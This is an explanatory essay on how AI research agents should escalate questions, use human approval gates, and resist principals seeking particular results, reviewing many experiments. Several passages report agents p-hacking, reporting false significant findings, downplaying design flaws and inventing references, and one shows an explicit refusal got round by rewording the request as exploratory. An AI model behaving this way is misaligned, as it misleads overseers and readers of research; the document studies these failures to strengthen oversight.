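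### Why the agent cannot ask about everything

Suppose the hospital study has 200 such choices, each with a 30% chance that the default is wrong. Asking about them all would take the manager 80 hours and save at most ten, because the statistician would repeat the same ten hours of checking however many defaults were wrong. Evaluated one at a time, the questions would seem to save three hours each, or 600 in total, because each estimate counts the same ten hours.

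Asking only one of the questions would save almost nothing, because with 200 open choices some other default is nearly certain to be wrong. With only two open choices, the chance that at least one default is wrong is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so the expected loss is 5.1 hours. Settling one choice reduces the loss to three hours, which saves 2.1 hours. Settling both saves all 5.1 hours, more than twice as much. Similarly, in Howard's example, knowing both its own cost and the rival's bid is worth about £10,000 more to the company than the sum of their separate values.

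An agent that evaluates questions one at a time, as in Dong and colleagues' method, can miss a pair worth asking together. If each question took 2.3 hours, asking either one alone would take more time than it saved, but asking both would take 4.6 hours and save 5.1.

The agent therefore has to reduce the number of open choices before it asks anything. The brief can settle some of them, and a materiality test can show that many others don't matter.

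### What the hours leave out

So far, the manager has always noticed the wrong definition. If nobody notices, the hospital may publish a false conclusion and extend useless reminders to every clinic, and other hospitals may copy it. A late answer can still prevent all of that harm, although the statistician would have to repeat the nine hours already spent. If the harm is equivalent to H hours of work, asking when 90% is committed pays as long as

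0.3 × (H − 9) > 0.4

or when H is more than about 10.3 hours. A false published conclusion could easily do more harm than that, so the agent should ask about a material choice even on the day of publication.

H is hard to quantify, partly because much of the harm falls on patients and readers rather than on the person who answers the question. The principal can at least state in the brief how the result will be used, so the agent doesn't treat a study that will decide hospital policy like an internal draft.

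Counting the hours also misses the bias that comes from choosing a definition after seeing the results. That bias is a strong reason to ask early, even if rerunning the analysis would take only seconds.

### How much an answer helps at different stages

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of timing by giving agents missing information at fixed points in a task. They used 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' set, covering tool use, office work and software repair. Each task lacked a *goal* (what to produce), an *input* (which data or file to use), a *constraint* (a rule or threshold), *context*, or a combination of these. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, they received a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the steps that the same model had needed with full instructions. In one further condition the agents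 had the full instructions from the start, and in another they never got the missing information.

The experiment took over 6,000 runs with four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which was used only for the tool-use tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
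|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool use | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, software repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, software repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, software repair | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents need to be told a missing goal within the first tenth of the work, while a missing input can wait until about halfway. In tool-use tasks, supplying the goal 10% of the way through worked nearly as well as giving full instructions, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. When one task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets, all the models chose JSON without further guidance, although the user wanted a CSV file. A correction at the halfway point made two of the three models discard several steps, and by 90%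 all three had already finished in the wrong format. A missing input does less damage because agents can sometimes find it themselves, for example by searching a database until they find the customer table.

The evidence for these limits is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In tool use, supplying an input halfway through the task raised the success rate by only 3 of a possible 24 points. In software repair, it raised the rate by 16 of a possible 20 points, but even a goal supplied 90% of the way through raised the rate from 46% to 71%. Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 31 task-model pairs, which may explain why some late answers led to better results than earlier ones. The office tasks show little about timing because the agents rarely solved them even with full instructions.

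The difference between tool use and software repair probably depends on how easily an agent can change its earlier work. The tool-use tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, and a wrong start used up many of them. Code and scripted statistical analyses are easier to revise, but a survey already sent to 2,000 patients is not. An agent should therefore settle the estimand and the primary outcome first, and any other choice before the first step that would be hard to repeat.

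When the models chose when to ask, they asked too late for missing goals. In 300 further sessions on office tasks, 100 for each model, GPT-5.2 asked its first question on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Agents may ask even less in ordinary use, because the models in these sessions were told that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it.

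GPT-5.2 asked 89 questions and succeeded in 3% of its sessions, while Claude asked 23 and succeeded in 11%. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than the number, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### What interruptions do to people

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether interruptions slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer emails as a human resources manager. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question. Excluding time spent on the questions, the interrupted rounds took about 20.5 minutes and the uninterrupted round 22.8. People made no more errors when interrupted, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. But their stress rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more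 frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose.

By contrast, Conard and Marsh found in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* that interruptions slowed down students doing a jigsaw puzzle. Of the 110 students, those who weren't interrupted were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. People may make up time by shortening an email, but they can't leave out pieces of a puzzle, and reviewing a statistical analysis is probably more like the puzzle.

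In real offices, people can take much longer to return to their work than the interruption itself lasts. For *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris observed 24 analysts, software developers and managers for over 700 hours. People spent an average of 11 minutes on a piece of work before switching or being interrupted, and 57% of these stretches ended in an interruption. In a Gallup interview, Mark said people took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to interrupted work. Not all of that time would be lost because of a question, since people typically worked on about two other tasks before returning.

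The office workers found interruptions most disruptive when they had to switch to a different project, and they sometimes found questions about their current work helpful. In the email experiment, however, related and unrelated questions were about equally stressful. It may still help if an agent asks while the principal is already working on the study, because the principal then has less to recall.

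An interruption also bothers people more at some points in a task than at others. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 people with a news story while they edited text, summarised a video or searched the web. Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher when the interruption came at the worst moments, such as halfway through an edit, than at the best ones, such as just after an edit. Timing had no significant effect on how long people took to finish the task or to return to it. An agent can't usually see what the principal is doing, but it can add questions to a list that the principal opens between tasks.

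These studies used questions that people could answer quickly, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. To answer a question about missing data, the principal has to remember the study, understand the options and think about the consequences, which is probably a greater burden than the interruption itself.

### When people stop reading the questions

Pu and colleagues point out that too many questions erode the user's trust. Principals who face constant requests may start to approve them without reading, often called *approval fatigue*. If the hospital manager considers only one request in ten, the questions prevent only a tenth of the errors they could have. The log will still list every choice as approved by a human, which may reassure a later reviewer.

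A trivial question therefore takes up the principal's time and also attention they might need for an important question. If the definition of a missed appointment is the 48th of 50 requests, the manager may well approve it with the rest without checking it carefully. The interruption experiments can't show how soon this happens, since they lasted only an hour or two. The principal's organisation can check for it by including a few obviously flawed proposals among the requests and counting how many the principal approves.

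### Making questions cheaper

*Batching* several questions into one message saves time because the manager has to recall the study's details only once. Suppose the manager spends 0.3 of the 0.4 hours per question recalling the details and 0.1 making the decision. Five separate questions then take two hours, while one message with all five takes 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.8 hours. Batching also makes it easier to settle choices that are only worth settling together.

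The agent should send its main batch of questions after it has explored the data but before it has fitted a model. By then it will have found many of the gaps it couldn't see from the brief alone, and it will have done little work that the answers could undo. The batch should leave out questions that depend on the answer to another. For example, if the manager may decide to drop late cancellations from the study, there is no point in asking in the same message how to handle missing cancellation times.

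A *question budget*, as in Dong and colleagues' method, limits how many questions the agent may ask, so the agent must rank them by what an answer would save. The agent may use up the budget early and then discover a problem it needs to ask about, such as a file that records cancellations for only half the clinics. The budget should therefore cover only choices with an acceptable default, and the agent should always be able to ask about a choice that changes what the conclusion means.

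If the agent continues with other work while it waits, the question causes less delay, although it still takes the manager 0.4 hours. The agent in the hospital study can link the records and write code that works with either definition. It should not start work that depends on the answer, because C(t) would then rise before the manager replied.

The least disruptive method is a *reversible default with a deadline*. The agent might write that it will leave out late cancellations unless the manager objects by Thursday at noon. If the manager agrees, they don't need to reply. LookOut handled unanswered questions similarly. It waited, longer if the user was likely to want its help, then displayed an apology and disappeared. When the day of a meeting was unclear, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. The hospital agent could likewise report no-shows and late cancellations separately,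 so that the manager could add them up later.

Proceeding with a default after a deadline is safe only if the agent can easily reverse it and nobody will act on the result in the meantime. If the deadline passes without a reply, the agent should list the choice in the report as its own, because a manager who hasn't replied hasn't agreed to it. If the choice is material, the agent should instead keep waiting and leave the steps that depend on it undone.

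## Human approval gates and what an escalation should say

An *approval gate* is a fixed point in the workflow that the agent may not pass without a human decision. It works even if the agent hasn't noticed that it made a choice worth escalating. For example, if the tutoring charity has to approve the outcome before the agent opens the scores, the charity will see that the agent picked reading, even if the agent never considered maths.

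Approval gates don't cover the choices an agent makes between them. If the charity approves the plan on Monday and the report on Friday, it may never find out that the agent narrowed the sample on Wednesday. People also can't set up gates for problems they didn't foresee. A study therefore needs both gates for the choices that always come up and questions from the agent when something unexpected happens. At each gate, the agent can also list everything it has changed since the last one, so that fewer changes go unnoticed. An approval should cover only the version the human saw, so it lapses if the agent later changes the sample.

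Paci suggests a broader rule that an agent should make no substantive decision about design, method or interpretation without explicit sign-off. The sign-offs go into the replication package, where readers can check them. But the agent still has to recognise that a decision is substantive, so this rule can fail in the same way as telling the agent to ask.

### The HLER experiment

The most direct evidence on gates in research comes from HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a group of language-model agents that propose a question about a dataset, analyse the data and write a paper. The first version, described in *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), had two gates, neither of which required a human to approve the method. At the first, the human chose a question from the agents' list or asked for a new list. At the second, the human decided whether the paper was credible and interesting enough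 to finalise.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a version with a third gate, where the human reviews the *identification strategy*, the argument for reading an estimate as cause and effect. The human approves the question and the strategy before seeing the final estimates. Fixed R code prepares the data and runs the statistical models, while the language model does only the reasoning and writing.

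They compared it with a version that had no gates and let the model write its own code. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical prompts for the reasoning agents they shared. Each version completed 25 runs on each of four datasets: UK Biobank, the China Health and Nutrition Survey, the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study, and a Qing-dynasty population register. Another 80 runs tested the gates and the fixed code separately, for a total of 280.

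Three experts judged every run by majority vote. They assessed whether the data could answer the question (feasibility), whether the design supported a causal claim (identification), and whether the text, numbers and references were consistent. These are the results of the 200 main runs:

| | Gates and fixed code | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Failed on feasibility | 17% | 63% |
| Failed on identification | 35% | 69% |
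| Failed on consistency | 22% | 71% |
| Counted as a failure overall | 16% | 72% |

The 80 extra runs used the two modern Chinese surveys, with 20 runs for each combination. The table gives the overall failure rates:

| | Gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Both features seem to help, but the evidence is stronger for the fixed code. Failures fell from 23 of 40 runs to 11 with the fixed code, and from 21 of 40 to 13 with the gates. If neither feature had any effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time for the fixed code and 12% of the time for the gates. Zhu and colleagues also see signs that the two reinforce each other, because removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, ten more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. They call this finding exploratory,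 and the extra ten points represent only two runs out of 20.

### When a refusal counts as a success

Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if a flawed study got through, and as a success if the human refused to publish because of a flaw. This is why only 16% of the gated runs counted as failures even though 35% failed on identification. At least 19 of the 100 gated runs must therefore have had a flawed design without counting as failures.

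This is a reasonable way to measure how many bad studies reach readers, which is what a publication gate is supposed to reduce. But it favours the gates by construction, because the version without gates could not refuse a study, and a human who refused everything would achieve a failure rate of zero. The identification figures better show how much the research itself improved. The full system roughly halved the share of flawed designs, from 69% to 35%, but cut the headline failure rate by more than three quarters. If the human refused at least 19 studies, at most 81 got through, and at least 20% of those were flawed.

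In one run, the human stopped a study only at the publication gate, although a warning about its design had appeared at the identification stage. The agents wanted to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme, and the fixed code showed that their trends had already diverged before the scheme began. In early drafts, the agents played this down.

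The experiment's gated version also had extra AI agents that helped with approvals, so some of the improvement may be due to more AI review. The experts weren't told which version had produced a run, but a record that ended in a human refusal could only have come from the gated one. Zhu and colleagues tested one model and did not measure whether different humans would have agreed. They also did not measure how long the humans spent at the gates, so nobody can calculate from this study how many human hours it takes to prevent one failure.

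Catching some of the failures didn't require a human. Of the 72 failures in the version without gates, the experts attributed 21 mainly to made-up references or facts, and a program can check whether a reference exists. Infeasible questions are partly preventable too. In Zhu and Wang's earlier test, before any human selection, 87% of the proposed questions were feasible when the agent first received a profile of the data, compared with 41% when it did not. It makes sense to check references and profile the data before a gate, so that the human can concentrate on the design.

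### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for how much of a person's attention should go to gates. For each stage of the work, the person has one unit of effort. They spend a share λ of it at that stage's gate and the rest on general oversight of the project. The quality of the work, Q, depends on this split:

ln Q = constant + ψ_Z(1 − λ) − χn·e^(−ψ_A·λ)

- n is the number of candidates the agent produces, such as possible designs
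- χ is higher when the candidates are closer to one another in quality
- ψ_A is how productive effort is at the gate
- ψ_Z is how productive effort is in general oversight

The last term is the burden of sorting out the candidates. Effort at the gate reduces that burden, but by less and less, while each unit taken from general oversight costs the same. The best share is the point where the two balance:

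λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χnψ_A / ψ_Z)

With the invented values χ = 2, ψ_A = 2 and ψ_Z = 4, the person should spend 55% of their effort at the gate if there are three candidates and 35% if there are two. With one candidate, the logarithm is zero and the formula assigns no effort to the gate. It also assigns none whenever χnψ_A is no larger than ψ_Z, which happens when the agent produces few candidates or general oversight is much more productive than the gate.

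Nobody has measured these quantities for a real project, and some of the formula's implications are strange. It assigns more effort to the gate when the candidates are more alike, although erratic output would seem to need more checking. The share also doesn't depend on how familiar the model is with the data, even though Zhu and colleagues expect gates to help most with unfamiliar data. Their results fit that expectation only loosely. The improvement was largest on the Qing-dynasty register, where failures fell from 88% to 16%, but among the other three datasets, the one that appears least often in the medical literature had the smallest improvement.

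The most serious omission is the harm that a false conclusion would do. The earlier rule for questions, p × L > c, includes this harm and also applies to gates. A gate is in effect a question that the agent asks in every study, so it is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents outweighs the burden of stopping every time. Gates are therefore most useful for choices that agents often get wrong, or where one mistake would be very harmful.

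### What the note should contain

A human at an approval gate can judge only what they are shown. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review requests from an office agent. Half of the requests would break a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless, but the agent built it from the raw invoices.

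The volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43% when they saw its exact details, and 33% when they could also see the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. The rate fell to 24% when the display organised the same facts around the combined consequence, for example that the agent was about to send the auditor a file built from raw invoices. The benefit of that last change is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer wrongful approvals to 4 points more. Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 92% with the short description to 86% with the fullest display, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

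A research agent should quote the relevant line of the brief, state exactly what it proposes to do, and explain the combined effect of that action and its earlier steps. It should link each claim to the evidence and point out any gaps. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recommends that agents also state a *reversal condition*, here a fact that would change the recommendation.

The clustering choice in the tutoring trial makes a good example. Normally the agent would just cluster by school and record it. But suppose the brief explicitly tells the agent to treat pupils as independent. The agent then needs permission to depart from it, and could send this note before opening the reading scores:

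| Part of the note | Text |
|---|---|
| Choice | How to calculate the uncertainty around the effect of tutoring on reading scores. |
| Reason for asking | The brief says "treat pupils as independent", but the assignment list shows that the charity drew whole schools. |
| Option A | Treat each pupil as a separate observation. The uncertainty would be right for a trial that had drawn pupils one by one. |
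| Option B | Group pupils by school. The uncertainty would be right for a trial that had drawn schools. |
| Same under both | The pupils, the reading test and the estimated effect. |
| Agent's default | B, because it matches the assignment list. |
| What would change this | A record showing that the charity drew pupils individually. |
| Results seen so far | None. The reading scores are still locked. |
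| What can be undone | The agent can rerun either option in minutes. Once anyone has seen the result, nobody can make this choice blind. |
| Without a reply | The reading scores stay locked. The agent continues with the attendance tables and sends a reminder on Thursday. |

The note leaves out how each option would affect the chance of a significant result. A note that said "Clustering by school makes the effect non-significant. Keep the method in the brief?" would invite the charity to choose the result it prefers. The agent also withholds its test on relabelled data, because this would reveal which option is more likely to produce a significant result. It can put the test in the log for the charity to read after answering. Careful wording can't blind everyone, since a statistician will know how clustering usually affects significance, but it keeps the actual result out of the decision.

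The note should also avoid a long account of how carefully the agent worked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who accepted wrong answers from a web-browsing agent often said its process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

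### Approval without scrutiny

People can read a clear note and still approve a bad proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most closely resembles a person signing off an agent's work. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent and handed in the code when they were satisfied. In some tasks the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the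 tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Advanced programmers in that study fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received wrong advice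 in half of their cases still scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received no wrong advice.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. In all four, experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. A researcher approving the design of their own study is more like the experts, so the worst figures may exaggerate the risk. But the radiologists were also doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced often followed wrong suggestions.

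Giving people more control or motivation may not be enough to keep their judgments accurate. *Putting a human in the loop* found that people who could adjust an algorithm's predictions were more willing to use it and more confident, but less accurate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback, but faulty AI answers still reduced their accuracy.

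### Getting a real decision

One remedy is to ask for the human's answer before showing the agent's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 150 people judged fictional defendants from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI system. When the advice was wrong, 66% of those who had not yet seen it judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. But the benefit mostly disappeared once the first group saw the advice and could revise their answers. Only 43% of them were then correct, not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the advice from the start.

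If the human's first answer differs from the agent's default, the human should have to give a reason before switching to the default, or a second person should review the choice. Collecting a first answer is not enough if the human can quietly replace it.

Hiding the default also makes people less accurate when the agent is right. In the two cases where the advice was correct, 63% of the people who saw it first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it. The agent should probably hide its default when the principal knows more, as with the choice between reading and maths, and show it when the question is technical, as with clustering.

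Warnings can help if they appear at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though it's unclear from the trial which cue helped. At a research gate, other models could rate the agent's proposal in the same way.

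A general reminder to be careful may wear off quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference suggests that a warning at the start of a project won't do much to keep a reviewer careful at an approval gate two weeks later.

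*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests several other measures, drawn mostly from research on automation. The human can choose between alternatives instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation, and can answer a short question, such as what assumption the approval depends on. Besides planting flawed proposals, the organisation can check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the metric, for example by leaving a request open for ten minutes without reading it.

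The human also needs to be able to refuse without wasting much work. A complete HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar in model usage, so refusing to publish its result wastes very little. In a study that surveys patients, a refusal at the end could waste months, so the most important gate comes before the agent sends the survey.

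## When the person asked wants a particular result

An approval gate works only if the human cares more about getting the right answer than about getting a particular result. Suppose the tutoring charity will lose a grant unless its programme works. The agent asks about the nine small choices that could together make the result significant, and shows which option raises the estimate for each one. The charity can then pick the higher option every time. Each choice is defensible, and the log shows that a human approved all nine.

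A principal who wants a particular result can learn from the agent's questions how to get it, which is a serious objection to escalation. But an agent that never asks isn't protected from its principal either, since the principal writes the prompt.

### Asking an agent for a result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analyse data from four published papers that had found no effect, using eight different prompts across 640 sessions. According to *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for auditing specification searches, both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. Both complied when the prompt instead asked them for an upper bound on the effect, and told them to try other approaches and report the most significant result. The agents wrote loops that tried combinations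 of settings, such as fixed effects and clustering, and ranked the output by significance. *Things Are Getting Stranger*, a set of notes from Free Systems, the research network behind the study, also reports that the agents complied as soon as the request sounded like legitimate exploration.

An upper bound can be useful, as long as readers know how the agent found it. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills* recommends that the agent calculate the bound, label it as the maximum of a search, report the whole search, and state that the p-value no longer has its usual meaning. This is probably better than refusing, since the principal can simply reword a refused request. Even a short search can produce a false positive. In the package's own test on data with no effect, a search that started from the preregistered analysis and stopped at the first significant result found one 64% of the time,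 after trying about 25 specifications.

An agent can report a false significant result even when the prompt doesn't mention significance. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The data had nine outcomes, each measured twice, so an agent that only picked the best of the 18 measures would find a significant result at most 60% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol probably also searched over other choices, such as subgroups or covariates. Some agents corrected for the number of tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

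Hints seem to affect results less than instructions do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four models test one hypothesis on each of three datasets: the red-card file, a trial of AI-assisted programming, and American election surveys. They fixed the estimand in advance and wrote five versions of the prompt: calling the hypothesis implausible, staying neutral, calling it plausible, asking for specifications that supported it, and openly encouraging p-hacking. Between the first version and the last, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. Results also varied between models, so a principal could sometimes get a different answer by switching models.

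A separate AI auditor read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs and rejected those with invalid methods or made-up results. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with the first three prompts, and 53% and 57% of the runs with the last two. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but did not close it.

A more capable model may not be harder to steer. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated data on hospital mergers with a known true effect. The models that were most accurate with a neutral prompt often changed their conclusions most when the prompt hinted at a desired outcome. One possible explanation they suggest is that a model that can identify more defensible options has more ways to reach the answer the user seems to want.

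### Opposite conclusions that both pass review

Miao, Pritchard and Zou, in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a belief and told them to analyse the data rigorously, but did not instruct them to confirm the belief. For example, some agents played a researcher who thinks that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and others played one who thinks the opposite. The experiment covered four questions, with 20 agents on each side of each question. Every agent fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one specification to report.

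On the immigration question, the estimates from the two sides' agents differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap that Borjas and Breznau measured between human teams with opposing views on immigration. A gap of 0.028 means that the human teams disagreed by 2.8 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures, which removed any real relationship.

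Beliefs probably had more influence here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues because each agent had to look at 100 results before choosing one. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical estimates. The gap between their estimates grew as they saw more results, and again when they chose what to report. Two agents, for example, saw similar, slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and planned to adjust for those. Either response would be defensible if the agent had chosen it before seeing the estimates.

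Most of the final analyses passed review. GPT-5.4 read a structured summary of each one and found no major error in 137 of 160 (86%), with no significant difference between the two sides. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%).

The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, because each summary described a single analysis, and nothing in a sound analysis shows that the agent discarded 99 others. Journal readers are in the same position. Kasirzadeh notes in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* that major machine-learning conferences have already accepted papers by AI research systems, even though such systems tend to pick easy benchmarks and look at test data.

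To detect selection, a reviewer needs a record of the search or a range of other defensible results for comparison. Bertran and colleagues' auditor read transcripts of the search, and the *m-value* that Miao and colleagues propose is based on comparison with other results. A reviewer who sees only the final analysis will also find nothing wrong with a choice made by a principal who wants a particular result, so the safeguards have to apply when the principal makes the choice.

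### Deciding without knowing the result

The simplest safeguard is for the principal to decide before there are any results. The near-zero gap in the first round suggests that this works, at least for agents. A detailed brief also leaves the agent fewer choices. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written specification for the red-card study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

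Deciding early prevents anyone from adapting the analysis to what the data show, and Gunsilius and colleagues point out that this flexibility is much of what makes agents useful. An early decision also doesn't help if the principal already knows the data. For example, anyone planning a new analysis of the red-card file can look up which covariates produced which results.

If a question comes up later, the agent can ask it without telling the principal which way each option would move the result, as in the blinded checks on materiality. Someone has to set this up, and the principal won't see possible signs of a coding error, such as an estimate that doubles after a trivial change.

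Withholding the direction of a result also fails if the principal can guess it. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a description of an analysis whether its estimate was positive. Given one positive and one negative analysis, it rated the positive one as more likely to be positive 92% of the time. A specialist might well know that analyses tended to give negative results when they counted all the immigrants living in a country and positive results when they counted new arrivals. But a person's guesses will often be worse than the classifier's, which had learned from thousands of results on the same data. The pro-immigration agent, for example, planned an adjustment that made negative results more likely on average.

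An agent that knows which result its principal wants may also slant the question it asks. A fresh session could write the question instead, given the brief but not the results or the principal's preference.

### Letting someone else decide

A colleague with no stake in the result can take over some of the decisions, as Green Lab's juries do. This takes more staff time. If three jurors each need as long as the hospital manager, 0.8 hours for a batch of five questions, the batch takes 2.4 person-hours. A small organisation may not have three suitable people.

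Jurors with no stake in the result can still disagree. The statisticians who reviewed the agents' analyses agreed only weakly (0.30 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On average, they passed 69% of the analyses. If their judgements were independent, a principal who consulted three reviewers and quoted whichever one approved would get an approval 97% of the time. The principal should therefore name the jurors before the run and accept the majority's decision.

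A jury also can't decide what the principal wants to know, so only the charity can choose between reading and maths. It makes sense for the principal to settle the choices that define the question, before any results exist, and for the jury to settle contested choices of method. If a choice about the question comes up after the principal has seen results, the agent should report the results of both versions and say when the choice arose.

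### Publishing the questions and answers

Readers can judge the principal's decisions if the report comes with a log of them. For each decision, the log should contain the agent's exact question, the answer, the reason for it, who answered and when, and which results that person had already seen. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should also publish their exact prompts, as they do code and data. This seems right, given how much the wording of the prompts changed what the agents did.

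The log may contain confidential information. Few people will read a long one, so the material choices should come first. A more serious weakness is that the principal can leave out unfavourable runs. One of Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a principal could repeat a similar study 20 times for about $34 and publish only the log of the most favourable run. The organisation's software can prevent this by registering every run as it starts, in a record that the principal can't delete.

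Publishing agents' reasoning might also deter them from searching for a favourable result. Free Systems describes an experiment that tests this by telling some agents that people will publish and review their reasoning.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a way to correct for the agent's own selection. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so mainly when the analysis looks favourable, the reported p-value is too low. The corrected value is

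corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

- u is the p-value that the agent reported
- a₁ is how often it chooses the same analysis on subsamples where that analysis gives a p-value of u or lower
- a₀ is how often it does so on the other subsamples

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.04 and chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.192) = 0.11, which is no longer significant. If the two rates were equal, the p-value would stay at 0.04. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to about 5%.

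Rerunning an agent hundreds of times works as a method only if the prompt doesn't depend on the data. If a principal answers a question after seeing the estimate, researchers can't rerun that step. Answers already in the brief don't cause this problem because every rerun includes them, which is another reason to settle choices early.

### When the principal should have the last word

The agent should still leave some decisions to the principal, who is accountable for the study and will have to explain or retract it if it is wrong. The principal also often knows things the agent doesn't, such as whether the state introduced a new reading test that year.

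Some evidence also suggests that human involvement improves the work. Brodeur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results in the social sciences. Teams without AI did as well as teams that used it as an assistant, and both did much better than teams that gave an AI only minimal guidance. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may be much smaller now. The more recent HLER experiment also suggests that human gates help, though less clearly.

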